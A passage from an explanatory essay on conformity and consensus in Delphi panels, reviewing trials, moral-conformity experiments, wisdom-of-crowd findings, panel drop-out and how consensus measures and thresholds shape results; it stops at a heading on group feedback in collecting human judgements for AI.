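This is some of the most useful evidence on conformity in real panels. If the reasons alone had produced the agreement, adding the numbers should have made no difference to it. The numbers apparently helped people settle on the same ratings without making them change their minds any more than the reasons alone did. That might be conformity, or the numbers might have helped members judge how widely others shared a reason. Brookes and colleagues knew of no study that had made the opposite comparison, between statistics alone and statistics with reasons, although RAND had tried something close to it with factual questions.

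Researchers can also ask people why they changed their scores. Fish and colleagues collected 2,298 explanations from members of panels on anal, gastric and prostate cancer, and could classify 2,068 of them. The most common reason, at 23%, was having had time to reflect. Another 21% involved considering an outcome from someone else's point of view, which the researchers call vicarious thinking. About two thirds of these, or 14% of all classified reasons, mentioned other members' scores.

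Patients often gave their own experience as a reason, sometimes because their condition had changed since the first round. No conformity experiment would include this reason, but it accounted for 20% to 28% of patients' reasons in the three panels. The rounds of the prostate survey were 19 weeks apart, long enough for someone to recover or get worse.

These figures rely on people's own explanations, so the 14% is better read as the share of changes that people were willing to attribute to others' scores than as the share that those scores caused. Giving a reason was optional, and fewer than a third of the gastric panel did so. People are also not very good at knowing what influenced them, and "I had time to reflect" is a more flattering explanation than "I saw that everyone else disagreed". Someone whose rating drifted from 6 to 7 for no particular reason would probably still offer one.

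### The missing arm

Participants in almost every arm of these trials saw some group's scores, and those in the one exception saw a group's reasons instead. The trials therefore compare kinds of influence but do not measure the total amount. Suppose both groups on a panel have a median score of 8 and everyone moves halfway toward whatever median they see. A trial comparing own-group feedback with both-groups feedback will then find no difference, although feedback has halved the dispersion in both arms.

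For the same reason, the fall from 1.88 to 1.69 among oesophageal panelists with own-group feedback has no clear cause. They may have been influenced by their peers' mean, come to understand the items better, or both. Only the extra fall in the other arm can be attributed to seeing the second group's scores.

Two rounds may also be too few to show the full effect. The protocol for the prostate trial, *A core outcome set for localised prostate cancer effectiveness trials*, included a third round in which members would see only the scores of people in their own arm, if enough of them replied. This would let small differences build up from round to round, as they would in separate panels. The published comparison covers the first two rounds.

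An organiser could include a no-feedback arm in a real project without spoiling it. The organiser could randomly choose a fifth of the members to rate everything again in the second round, seeing only their own earlier scores, and then show them the group's summary before a third round. Their second ratings would measure how much scores change without group feedback, and they would still see everyone's views before the final list.

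### When patients and professionals disagree

Brookes and colleagues recommend showing every member each group's scores separately, because this may improve agreement between the groups. In the review by Barrington and colleagues, 21 of the 48 projects that reported whose scores they showed did this. Separate scores are better than a pooled summary, which can mostly reflect the larger group's opinion without members being able to tell. The median project in the review had 2.7 professionals for every patient. At that ratio, if patients average 7 and professionals 5, the pooled mean is about 5.5, which is 1.5 points below the patients' average but only half a point above the professionals'. If both groups moved the same fraction of the way towards the pooled mean, patients would move three times as far.

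Separate summaries let members decide whose view to give more weight on a given item. A surgeon probably knows more about whether counting lymph nodes is useful, and a patient knows more about living with blood in the stool. Professionals seem to pay attention to patients. In the oesophageal project, professionals who saw patients' scores kept 21 items, compared with 16 for those who saw only their colleagues' scores. Among the explanations Fish and colleagues collected, 103 mentioned patients' scores, 14 mentioned professionals' scores and 27 mentioned both. Professionals had supplied about twice as many explanations as patients, but that accounts for only part of the imbalance.

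But agreement between the groups is not always an improvement. Passing blood would meet the 70% threshold among patients who saw only one another's scores (79%), but not among those who also saw the professionals' scores (55%). The second group had a good reason to lower their ratings if they learnt that the symptom is a poor guide to whether surgery worked. But if they simply deferred to surgeons about what matters to patients, the panel lost the information it had recruited them to provide. Patients cannot tell from a mean of 5 why professionals rated the item low, so separate summaries would be more useful if they included each group's reasons.

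Williamson and colleagues describe how OMERACT, an international group that develops core outcome sets in rheumatology, began its work in 1992 without patients. Fatigue emerged as a major outcome in rheumatoid arthritis only at a 2002 workshop on the patient's perspective. If a few patients had instead joined a large professional panel and seen a pooled median, they might well have lowered their own ratings of fatigue before anyone noticed the disagreement. An organiser can guard against this by publishing each group's first-round ratings alongside the final list, and by discussing any item that patients rated highly at first but that later fell below the threshold.

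## Conformity in moral judgement outside panels

Psychologists who study moral judgement often include a control group that isn't shown other people's views, which the panel trials lacked. Their participants judge short invented stories rather than items for a medical list, and the answers have no consequences. But comparing the groups gives an estimate of how much other people's opinions can change a moral judgement.

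### Answering in front of others

Many of these experiments adapt a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each participant answered aloud after several others, who were secretly working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. When they did, participants repeated it about a third of the time. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 125 such studies with an average effect size of 0.89, which is large for psychology.

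Kundu and Cummins adapted Asch's conformity experiment by replacing the line comparisons with moral dilemmas. Capuano and Chekroun describe the conformity effect as strong, but its size is uncertain because only 33 students took part in the experiment.

Paruzel-Czachura (2024) used a similar design with 120 adults on Zoom. Some participants answered the dilemmas alone. Others answered them aloud, on camera, after four actors posing as fellow participants. On eight of the dilemmas, all four actors gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier studies. The table shows the four of these dilemmas in which someone harms a victim directly.

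| Is it acceptable to… | Actors' answer | "Yes" when alone | "Yes" after the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the arm of a terrorist's son to stop a bomb? | No | 78% | 62% |
| Shoot a dying sailor so that the rest of the crew has enough oxygen? | No | 68% | 57% |
| Take a healthy man's organs to save five patients? | Yes | 0% | 15% |
| Let a daughter be sexually exploited to feed the family? | Yes | 0% | 17% |

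Nobody who answered alone accepted either of the last two acts, so noise can hardly explain why about one in six did after hearing four strangers accept them. Answers to all eight dilemmas moved toward the actors', by about 14 percentage points on average, although only four of the shifts were statistically significant. Each time, the actors changed the answers of a net 14% to 21% of the people who would otherwise have disagreed with them. The researchers expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are more complex than line comparisons, but they found less. Nobody answered again in private, so it is unclear how many of those who conformed had changed their minds and how many just preferred not to object on camera.

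Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, collected private answers only before the group session. At home, 103 participants from a Polish university read 20 short stories and judged whether the person in each was mainly good or mainly bad. In one story, a woman gets a job because her father is friends with the boss. About two weeks later, the participants judged the same people aloud, after hearing three actors who always gave the opposite of the participant's first answer. Participants changed 43% of their judgements.

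That figure probably overstates the actors' influence. The actors always took the opposite side, so every change of answer counted as conformity, including changes due to noise. The researchers had also deliberately chosen ambiguous stories, and there was no control group. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgements are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 over six to eight days. But if yes-or-no answers correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 and people are evenly split, 15% to 20% of the answers change anyway.

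The study's significance tests don't solve this problem, because they compare how many people switched from "good" to "bad" with how many switched the other way. For a story about a cheerleader who boos her own team, 56 of the 103 participants changed their answer, more than for most of the stories, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.89) because the switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

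In a second experiment, 138 participants from a British university wore virtual-reality headsets and answered after three computer-generated figures had answered. They changed 30% of their judgements when they believed people controlled the figures and 26% when they believed an AI did, but the difference was not significant. These rates are not far above what noise alone might produce.

### Seeing only a number

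Delphi panelists never hear one another speak, and some experiments suggest that this matters a great deal for conformity. Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality*, found that people conformed when judging violations of moral norms, especially when other people were present. According to Paruzel-Czachura, they found no such effect when participants only read the others' answers on a screen and typed their own.

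Paruzel-Czachura cites several other experiments in which written figures alone, shown on a screen, changed people's moral judgements. In one, 592 American online workers read about either a family that ate its dead pet dog or passengers on a sinking lifeboat who sacrificed an injured man. They anonymously rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). Before rating it, some read that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had rated the act as condemnable, some read that the same number had rated it as acceptable, and the rest read neither.

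| | Told others condemned it | Told nothing | Told others accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating the dog | 7.09 | 6.26 | 5.80 |
| Sacrificing the passenger | 6.08 | 5.43 | 4.82 |

The two statements produced ratings about 1.3 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Neither statement changed ratings significantly compared with no statement, so the size of each effect is less certain. Both statements were true, because the researchers took the numbers from an earlier survey, but they left out everyone who had answered differently. An organiser could therefore push ratings in either direction without lying. Showing a median or a histogram of the whole panel makes this harder.

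*The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, by Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory, reports the experiment most like a Delphi. Participants rated decisions in moral dilemmas alone and again after seeing other people's ratings. In a sample of 363, people tended to conform online. In a further sample of 346, people with utilitarian inclinations (judging acts by their overall consequences) conformed more often and to a greater extent than those with deontological inclinations (judging acts by rules, such as a rule against killing).

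*Are utilitarians more conformist?* (2022), a Marginal Revolution blog post about this finding, suggests another explanation. Utilitarianism may give people a clearer method for reaching an answer, just as people who all do the same arithmetic are more likely to agree than people who guess. But people doing the same arithmetic should agree before they see one another's results, so this explains agreement among utilitarians better than it explains why they move toward a group.

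Whether people conform may also depend on what the majority believes. Bostyn and Roets (2016), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, showed participants made-up majority opinions and found that they conformed to deontological majorities but not to consequentialist ones, which favour the act with the best overall outcome. One possible reason is that endorsing the sacrifice of someone for the greater good makes people look less trustworthy, which discourages them from agreeing with a consequentialist majority. Hennig and Rebholz, in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, point out that the original experiments measured judgements only after participants had seen the majority opinion, so they could not show that anyone had strategically changed an answer.

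The asymmetry may not be general. In the Zoom experiment, actors who approved of a direct harm moved answers by 15 and 17 points, and those who opposed it moved answers by 11 and 16. A series of experiments in Russia found the reverse, with more conformity to consequentialist majorities. An organiser therefore can't assume that one side of a moral disagreement will attract more followers.

People with strong moral convictions seem to conform somewhat less. Capuano and Chekroun describe an experiment by Aramovich and colleagues in which 170 students gave their opinions on torture in an online chat. The students conformed more in public than in private, but the majority still influenced the opinions they gave afterwards. Those who saw torture as a matter of moral conviction resisted more in both settings. Conformity also varies with the kind of norm. In experiments by Lisciandra and colleagues,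 people conformed less on moral norms than on norms of decency or social convention. Bocian's Polish participants changed 32% of their judgements about people who had harmed someone, compared with 46% to 52% for unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. A single figure for conformity across a whole panel would hide these differences. Ratings may stay dispersed on items where members have firm moral views, while those on other items converge.

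Other people's approval can also be part of what a person is judging. Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025), in *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, found that even harmful acts became more acceptable when presented as supported by consensus. The effect was stronger for stories set in distant times or alien societies, where people may think that local approval helps determine what is allowed. Similarly, someone rating how acceptable it is to talk loudly on a train has good reason to care whether other passengers mind, but less reason to care about the opinions of raters who will never share the train with her.

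### Which kind of influence a value question invites

A consensus is worth more if panelists treated one another's ratings as evidence than if they changed their own to fit in. Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, tested whether the type of question affects which happens. They asked groups to discuss either a question with a correct answer or one that called for a moral or other value judgement. Some groups had to decide unanimously, others by majority.

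Kaplan and Miller analysed what group members said and found that informational influence was more common on issues with a correct answer, and pressure to agree was more common on issues of value. The pattern was stronger when groups had to be unanimous. Members' preferences shifted most when they had to agree unanimously on a question of value, and they were least satisfied when they decided such a question by majority.

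Kaplan and Miller's result seems to be bad news for a panel that rates importance or acceptability, but it doesn't show that everyone who moved was afraid of standing out. They count only shared facts and arguments as informational influence, and put the effect of other members' preferences under pressure to agree. By that definition, a median given without reasons can never inform anyone. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) used a broader definition, under which another person's judgement can itself be evidence about reality. A surgeon who defers to patients because they know more about fatigue is using their judgement as evidence, but Kaplan and Miller's analysis would put her move under pressure to agree.

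Privacy should also reduce the pressure to agree. Kaplan (1984), in *How do people influence in jury deliberation?*, concluded from earlier research that this pressure is likely to dominate when answers are public, the issue involves values and members want the group to hold together. Informational influence is more likely when answers are private, the issue has a correct answer and members concentrate on the task. In an anonymous panel on a normative question, the private answers therefore favour informational influence, while the focus on values favours pressure. Instructions may also matter. *Effectiveness of Informational and Normative Influences in Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which participants exchanged notes with four supposed group members. Notes applying pressure were more effective when the instructions stressed harmony, and informative notes were more effective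 when the instructions stressed finding the best decision. Asking panellists to help reach consensus may therefore be a poor way to introduce a questionnaire, because it could make pressure more effective.

Deutsch and Gerard's experiment is some of the best evidence on anonymity, although it used Asch's line-judgement task instead of moral questions. They tested 101 students under several conditions, with 11 to 15 students in each condition described below. The group gave a wrong answer on 24 trials.

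| How the student answered | Average number of the group's errors repeated |
|---|---|
| Aloud, face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymously, by pressing a button | 5.92 |
| Anonymously, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |
| Anonymously, after noting an answer on an erasable pad | 3.90 |
| Anonymously, after writing it on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |

Anonymity reduced conformity by only about a sixth, although some students had not realised that their answers were anonymous. Belonging to a group with a shared prize more than doubled conformity. The prize rewarded accuracy, so copying an obvious error could only hurt the group's chances. Yet seven of the 15 students mentioned feeling obliged to the others. Panelists who feel jointly responsible for a core outcome set may feel a similar obligation, even if they remain anonymous to one another.

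The last row is more encouraging for Delphi panels, because their members also record a first answer that the organiser can see. This should make them conform less than people who answer only after hearing the group. But the students gave their answers moments after writing them down, and nobody had invited them to reconsider. A Delphi organiser does invite members to reconsider, so changing a rating is less embarrassing and the protection is probably weaker.

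People who change their answers sometimes reassess the evidence too. In *Disentangling Normative and Informational Influence in Group Decision Making*, Garcia had mock jurors vote and rate how convincing the evidence was, before and after learning the opinions of a group of actors. Capuano and Chekroun review a related experiment with 241 students, in which changes in how students rated the evidence partly explained changes in their votes. This suggests informational influence, although jurors may also decide to join the majority first and then find the evidence for its verdict more convincing.

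### Estimates with a right answer

On questions of fact, researchers can also compare changes in the spread of answers with changes in their accuracy. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) did this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, using an experiment that Mavrodiev and colleagues later reanalysed. Between rounds, the 144 students in Zurich saw the group's mean, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They sat in separate cubicles, and the researchers paid them only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to agree.

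When students saw other people's estimates, the estimates converged strongly, but the error of the group as a whole did not fall significantly. When they saw nothing, neither changed much. Lorenz and colleagues explain the relation between diversity and accuracy with an identity:

squared error of the group's mean = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 120 and 180. Their mean is 110, so the mean's squared error is 100. The average squared error of the individual guesses is 2,200, and their variance is 2,100. If everyone then moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 85, 95, 115 and 145. The average squared error of the individual guesses falls to 625 and the variance to 525, but the mean's squared error is still 100. After two more rounds of moving halfway, the guesses range from about 104 to 119,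 which excludes the true answer.

Lorenz and colleagues also report that students became more confident although the group had not become more accurate. This added confidence was partly justified. By the identity, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the individual members must have become more accurate on average, so a student was right to trust her revised guess more than her first one.

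Feedback can still help a crowd. In Dalkey's almanac experiments more medians improved than worsened, partly because students with better answers tended to keep them. The effect also depends on which summary people see. In Zurich the group's error fell slightly, mainly when students saw the mean. The typical guess was 12% to 55% too low, but a few huge guesses had made the mean much larger than most estimates, so it pulled most students' guesses up, toward the true value. If the typical guess had been too high, showing the mean would probably have made the group less accurate.

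For a moral rating, the variance is the only term in the identity that anyone can calculate, because the other two require a true value. Without a true value, an organiser also cannot pay people for accuracy, and paying them to match the final median would reward conformity.

Lorenz and colleagues mention an experiment on musical taste which suggests that the result of conformity can be arbitrary. When researchers published the number of downloads, almost any song of average quality could become a hit. Chituc and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020), in *Moral conformity and its philosophical lessons*, argue that moral conformity leads to unreliable judgements, even though people often seem to conform because they want to be right. This worry is reasonable because chance determined whether the online workers read that others had condemned or accepted an act, and so partly determined their ratings.

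### Agreement reached by argument

People might have better grounds for agreeing if they exchanged reasons instead of numbers. The second part of the experiment with the online workers tested this with 1,002 people and the same two stories. Some read that 75 earlier participants had condemned or accepted the act, and also read a typical comment. The comment either gave a reason, such as that it is never right to take a life, or expressed an emotion, such as outrage at the "barbaric passengers".

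The researchers measured how far ratings moved toward the displayed opinion, compared with the ratings of people who had read nothing. When the opinion came with a reason, ratings moved by 1.09 points for the dog and 0.86 for the lifeboat. When it came with an emotional comment, they moved by 0.27 and 0.08 points. Both kinds of comment appeared with the same head count, so people who simply followed the crowd would have moved equally far with either. In the first part of the study, a head count with no comment had moved ratings by about 0.6 points, which suggests that the emotional comment may have weakened the effect of the head count. This comparison is rough because the two parts used different participants and head counts.

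Everyone in the experiment who read a reason also saw a number, so the experiment does not show the effect of reasons alone. In the panel trial, members who saw only reasons changed their opinions as much as the others but agreed less, which suggests that reasons change people's minds without necessarily leading them to agree.

Discussion can also move a whole group in one direction. Keshmirian (2022) had groups of four or five people judge moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. Paruzel-Czachura reports that people's judgements in this study were more utilitarian when they could discuss the best solution than when they judged alone. A pull toward the median would not move the median itself, so something else probably influenced the groups.

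Discussion may shift people's judgements even without a good argument. When Kaplan and Miller's groups discussed questions of value, members influenced one another more through preferences than through facts and arguments. A shift could also come from a persuasive speaker, a one-sided set of arguments, or people feeling less responsible for a harsh decision when they share it. Discussion also brings back the dominant talkers whom Dalkey wanted to exclude. Circulating written reasons without names or numbers avoids some of these problems, though members may still infer the majority's view from how often a reason appears.

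Agreement based on reasons still has an advantage that an experimenter could test. Someone who has accepted an argument should be able to apply it to a new case, and should reconsider if one of its premises turns out to be false, whereas someone who changed their rating because of a median can only guess what the group would say about the new case. Suppose two groups end with the same average rating for sacrificing the lifeboat passenger, one after reading reasons and the other after seeing a median. The experimenter could then give both groups a similar story in which the passenger volunteers. If the first group's members had accepted that nobody may choose who gets thrown off, their ratings should change in a predictable way. The second group's ratings should scatter about as widely as those of people who had never seen a median.

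## What the records of completed panels show

Most organisers don't randomise anything, but they usually keep every member's ratings from every round. Researchers who reanalyse these ratings can see how people behave in panels whose results matter, sometimes with hundreds of members. They have more trouble telling why a rating changed, because every member saw the feedback, had time to think, and could leave.

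### How many ratings change, and in which direction

In the three cancer panels that Fish and colleagues studied, between 84% and 97% of members changed at least one rating in the second round, and between 60% and 90% moved at least one across a boundary, for example from 6 to 7. These percentages are high partly because the questionnaires were long. A member with a 4% chance of changing each of 70 ratings would have about a 94% chance of changing at least one.

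The share of ratings that change is more informative, and varies a lot. It was about half in the trials by Brookes and colleagues, but 11% in the schizophrenia panels, whose members could only answer "relevant" or "not relevant". Williamson and colleagues describe another core outcome project in which participants changed only a small percentage of their ratings. In *Unlocking the potential for digital mental health technologies in the UK*, just under half the panel members changed any of their scores after seeing the group's scores, nearly always by one to three points.

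Some panels hardly change their ratings between rounds. Abu El Kheir-Mataria, El-Fawal and Chun (2023), in *Global health governance performance during Covid-19, what needs to be changed*, asked 30 experts to rate 72 statements on a seven-point scale. They told the experts to consider the group's mean and standard deviation before deciding whether to keep their scores. The averages barely changed in the second round, and after that round all but one of the experts kept every score. Members could vote either for themselves or for the organisation they represented, which may explain some of this, since an official stating her government's position can't easily change it to match the group's mean.

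The direction of change is hard to summarise. In the schizophrenia panels, Barrios and colleagues found that members changed about 9% of their answers on items with at least 75% support and 20% on items with less. Below 75%, they classed 13.7% of all answers as changes toward the group's opinion and 6.2% as changes away from it. They also classed more than half of the original answers on these items as disagreeing with the group, so "the group's opinion" cannot have meant the majority answer, and changes toward it were not necessarily conformity. The figures make sense if it meant "not relevant", whatever most members had said. On that reading, average support fell from about 54% to 46%.

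Most of the changes cancelled out. On items with more than 75% support, six in every ten changed answers went from "not relevant" to "relevant" and four went the other way, so average support rose only from 88% to 90%. An organiser who looks only at the group's percentages will miss most of the changes.

Barrios and colleagues cite several studies in which members who changed their opinion tended to move toward the majority, including a study of a panel on agriculture and forestry policy (Makkonen, Hujala and Uusivuori, 2016). Some of this tendency may be noise.

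Panellists report more group influence when asked about it directly than when asked to explain particular changes. Fish and colleagues cite a questionnaire by Turnbull in which 83% of respondents said they considered other members' scores when they rated again. Panellists mentioned those scores in only 14% of the reasons that Fish and colleagues classified. The two figures are compatible, because a panellist may consider the group's scores for every item but change only a few of her own in response.

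### When the change happens

Most of the change seems to come in the second round. In *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse*, average agreement rose from 76% in the first round to 81% in the second and 82% in the third. Ratings changed significantly on 13 items between the first two rounds and on three between the last two. The pull model predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if members came to understand the items better, since they need to clear up a misreading only once.

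Much of the final agreement may exist before anyone sees feedback. In *Consensus on Integrated Care for Older People Among Dutch Experts*, Ahmed, van den Muijsenbergh and Vrijhoef (2021) asked 17 experts how relevant 71 items were to care programmes for frail older people. The panel agreed on 51 items in the first round. For the other 20, the experts saw the median, the interquartile range and whether the panel had reached consensus, and then agreed on six more. So 51 of the 57 agreements, or 89%, came before any feedback.

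The other six are less certain, because the experts re-rated only the items that had failed, so an accepted item could never later be rejected. Suppose support for an item is so close to the threshold that noise gives it a 50% chance of passing in each round. Its chance of being accepted within two rounds is then 75%. Dropping accepted items saves time, but the organiser can't check whether the agreement on them was stable.

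Something besides a pull toward the median probably changed the ratings in this panel too. Of the 20 items, eight had a median between 4 and 6 in the first round, but only three did in the second. A pull toward the median alone would have left the medians unchanged. The experts may have reconsidered and found more of the items relevant. Or they may have read "no consensus" as a request to reach one, and because the panel had rejected no items, rating the item higher was the obvious way to do so. Drop-out cannot explain the shift, because Ahmed and colleagues analysed only people who completed both rounds.

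### A public platform with a displayed median

Panellists are usually professionals who know that the organiser wants agreement. Krishnan and colleagues (2014) instead studied members of the public, who did not have to agree on a list. On the California Report Card, a website for political participation, people gave the state letter grades on issues such as its implementation of the Affordable Care Act, a federal health insurance law. They then saw the median grade and could change their own.

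In a dataset of 9,390 ratings, Krishnan and colleagues found statistically significant evidence of what they call social influence bias, the tendency to conform to a community's norm. Their models predicted the changed grades with a normalised error of 12.8% and reduced the measured bias by 76.3%.

The result suggests that people will move toward a median even when nobody is trying to reach consensus. It has one advantage over evidence from a Delphi, which is that people who can revise a grade on the spot have less time to forget it or to have new experiences. But the website had no comparison group that could revise without seeing the median, and people correcting a misclicked grade would also tend to move toward the middle.

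The models' success matters less for a site like this one than for a shop that shows customers the average rating before they give their own. The shop can only estimate what its customers would have said on their own, while the organiser of a Delphi already has everyone's uninfluenced ratings from the first round.

### When people leave

Agreement can also rise because the people who disagree stop answering. Suppose that nobody in the earlier panel of ten changes a rating, but the three lowest raters don't return. Six of the remaining seven (86%) rate the item 7 to 9, so it passes. The table compares this with the earlier example with a pull of 0.5, in which everyone stayed.

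| | First round | The three lowest leave | Everyone moves halfway to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 3, 3, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5, 5, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8 |
| Share rating 7 to 9 | 60% | 86% | 70% |
| Share rating 1 to 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 2.32 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Interquartile range | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Pairs of raters with the same rating | 11% | 19% | 27% |

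On most of these measures, three departures produce more agreement than a rather strong pull on all ten members.

*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* reports a panel in which the number of statements with any disagreement fell from seven to two over three rounds. But two participants who disagreed with one of the statements did not respond in the second round, which made agreement with it look higher than it was.

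Drop-out is usually large enough to matter. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies. In those whose panels did not grow, the final panel was on average 19% smaller than the first. If 57 of 100 members rate an item 7 or higher and 19 of the others leave, support rises from 57% to 70% (57 of 81). Average drop-out could therefore lift an item to a 70% consensus threshold without anyone changing a rating. This is the worst case, because everyone who left had rated the item below 7. If the 19 left at random, support would stay at about 57%.

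It is unclear whether dissenters are more likely to leave. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that they may be, and that consensus would then look stronger than it is. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* considers two other possibilities, that those who leave are the worst panellists or the busiest. The reasons people give for leaving favour the second explanation. Of the nine who left the second round of the panel in *Beyond the canvas*, five cited lack of time, three personal reasons and one lack of interest. However, panellists who saw no point in continuing to disagree with everyone might also say they were busy.

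Comparing the first-round ratings of those who left and those who stayed is a better test. In *Defining Quality Standards for Intensive Home Based Treatment Programs for Youth*, 74 people rated standards in the first round and 38 completed the second. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups' first ratings. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive. It seems to have used a significance threshold of 0.001, and with groups of 38 and 36, the averages would have to differ by about 0.8 standard deviations to count as significant. Comparing averages would also miss the loss of dissenters at both ends of the scale. If one person who rated an item 1 and another who rated it 9 both left, their average would be an unremarkable 5.

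Other organisers compare only the backgrounds of the members who left and those who stayed. *Delphi consensus of specialist radiologists on imaging criteria for gadolinium contrast use* reports that 7 of 21 members left after the first round and that their experience and specialties were broadly similar to those of the members who stayed. But radiologists with similar experience and specialties can hold opposite views about when to use contrast. The later rounds were fully anonymous, so the researchers could not check who left after the second round.

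*Core outcomes in neonatology* has a more useful plan. It compared the first-round scores of people who left with those of people who finished. If the two groups differed on an outcome, it checked whether the difference would have changed that outcome's place on the list. A small difference could decide the result for an item with 69% support but would hardly matter for one with 95%.

Analysing only people who complete every round, as Ahmed and colleagues did, stops drop-out from looking like a change of opinion. In the example, it would give 86% in both rounds, correctly showing that nobody changed their opinion. But the item would still pass, although only 60% of the original panel supported it. Keeping people in the panel is better. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues, cited by Schifano and Niederberger, 61% responded when the organisers invited everyone to each round, including those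 who had missed the previous one, compared with 46% when they invited only previous respondents.

Published totals often don't show how much of a change between rounds came from panel members dropping out. In *A new trial monitoring plan (TMP) template for clinical trials*, the number of items that more than 70% of the panel rated critical rose from 22 of 66 to 37 of 72. Between the rounds, seven members left, three joined and the list grew by six items.

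### How the measure affects the result

In the table above, the panel's agreement appears highest after three members leave when measured by the interquartile range, but after everyone moves when measured by the share of matching pairs. Birko, Dove and Özdemir, in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, used a simulation to test how much such measures depend on the panel. They gave imaginary experts random first ratings from 1 to 10. In two further rounds, each expert moved toward the average of the nearest cluster of opinion. The Group Conformity Index is the share of that distance the experts covered. It works like the pull α, except that it applies to a cluster instead of the whole panel.

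The simulation used 12 questions, 20 experts and a conformity of 0.5, and varied one of these at a time. The table gives the largest difference that each variation made to five of the nine measures, where 1 is the largest difference possible.

| Measure of consensus | Conformity from 0 to 1 | Panel size from 6 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.504 | 0.021 |
| Pairs of experts with the same rating | 0.480 | 0.015 |
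| Share choosing the most popular rating | 0.429 | 0.116 |
| Share in the most popular cluster | 0.200 | 0.130 |
| Interquartile range | 0.083 | 0.396 |

The number of questions had almost no effect on measured agreement. Conformity had a large effect, which could not have come from a shared opinion among the experts because their first ratings were random. Of the nine measures, kappa was the most sensitive to conformity. It is meant to correct for agreement due to chance, but it does not correct for agreement that arises because raters have moved toward one another.

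Conformity seems to have little effect on the interquartile range here, but that probably depends on how the experts moved. When each expert joins the nearest cluster, the clusters stay apart and the middle half of the panel can still span several of them. The range would narrow much more if the experts moved toward one pooled median. It also varied by about 3.6 points with panel size, so a rule such as "an interquartile range of 2 or less" may be much easier to meet in some panels than in others.

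Thresholds can be just as arbitrary. Abu El Kheir-Mataria and colleagues treated their experts' refusal to change scores as a sign of consensus, although unchanging scores show only stability. They also required a standard deviation of no more than 1.35, which 57 of the 72 statements met. They converted this limit from a limit of 1 on a five-point scale by assuming that the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean. But stretching a five-point scale to seven points makes every gap 1.5 times as wide, so the equivalent limit is 1.5. Eleven of the 15 statements that failed had standard deviations of 1.4 or 1.5 after rounding, so the conversion may have produced most of the panel's apparent disagreement.

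The length of the scale also affects how much consensus a panel reaches. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison by Lange and colleagues of scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% threshold. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. De Meyer and colleagues also found more consensus on a nine-point scale than on a three-point one. In both studies, though, the number of points that counted as agreement varied with the scale. If people answered at random, a third of them would choose 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale. On a five-point scale, a fifth would choose 5 and two fifths would choose 4 or 5, so an organiser can double the apparent support for an item by counting both. Both teams thought that results from three-point scales were easier to interpret and act on.

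In Schifano and Niederberger's review, only 36% of studies reported defining consensus before the ratings could influence the definition. Another 3% defined it afterwards, and 61% did not say when they defined it. The field as a whole probably does worse, because the reviewers had already excluded 194 of 490 papers for being unclear about either the consensus criterion or whether they used a real Delphi.

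Nearly half of the studies (46%) also gave no clear rule for when to stop. About 30% stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23% when they had reached consensus and only 9% when the ratings were stable.

Schifano and Niederberger recommend following a reporting guideline such as DELPHISTAR, which covers Delphi studies in the social and health sciences. Fish and colleagues would also like organisers to report how they presented the feedback and how much time passed between rounds. For studying conformity, the most useful addition would be an anonymised file of each member's rating of each item in every round, including those of members who left. Most of the uncertainties in this section come from having only totals for the group.

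### Agreement between separate panels

Giving the same items to two separate panels, as RAND did with two groups of students in its work on values, is a better test of a consensus than watching either panel converge. The trials within core outcome projects come close to this design when they divide a panel at random.

The same test would suit the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, in which a panel of doctors rates how appropriate a treatment is for many types of patient, meets to discuss the ratings, and rates again. A persuasive member can sway the whole panel at the meeting, and no one could tell from the final ratings alone that another panel might have decided differently.

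Separate panels will often disagree by chance, especially about borderline items. Suppose 65% of a profession would rate an item 7 or higher and an organiser draws two panels of ten. Each has about a 51% chance of reaching the 70% threshold, so they would agree only about half the time. With 100 members each, they would agree about 71% of the time, usually by rejecting the item. Feedback doesn't remove this difference, because each panel moves toward its own median.

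Panels can also agree by chance. If two panels each accept 80% of a list at random, they will agree on about 68% of the items, because they both accept 64% and both reject 4%. Agreement of 90% would then be 22 points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.69. Kappa is a reasonably good measure here because members of the two panels have not influenced one another.

Agreement between panels beyond chance shows that the result does not depend much on who happened to be on the panel or on what the first few members said. The result may still be wrong, since panels from one profession may share a bias. If two panels of surgeons both rate fatigue as unimportant, the organiser would learn more from the first-round ratings of a panel of patients than from a third panel of surgeons.

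## Group feedback in collecting human judgements for AI

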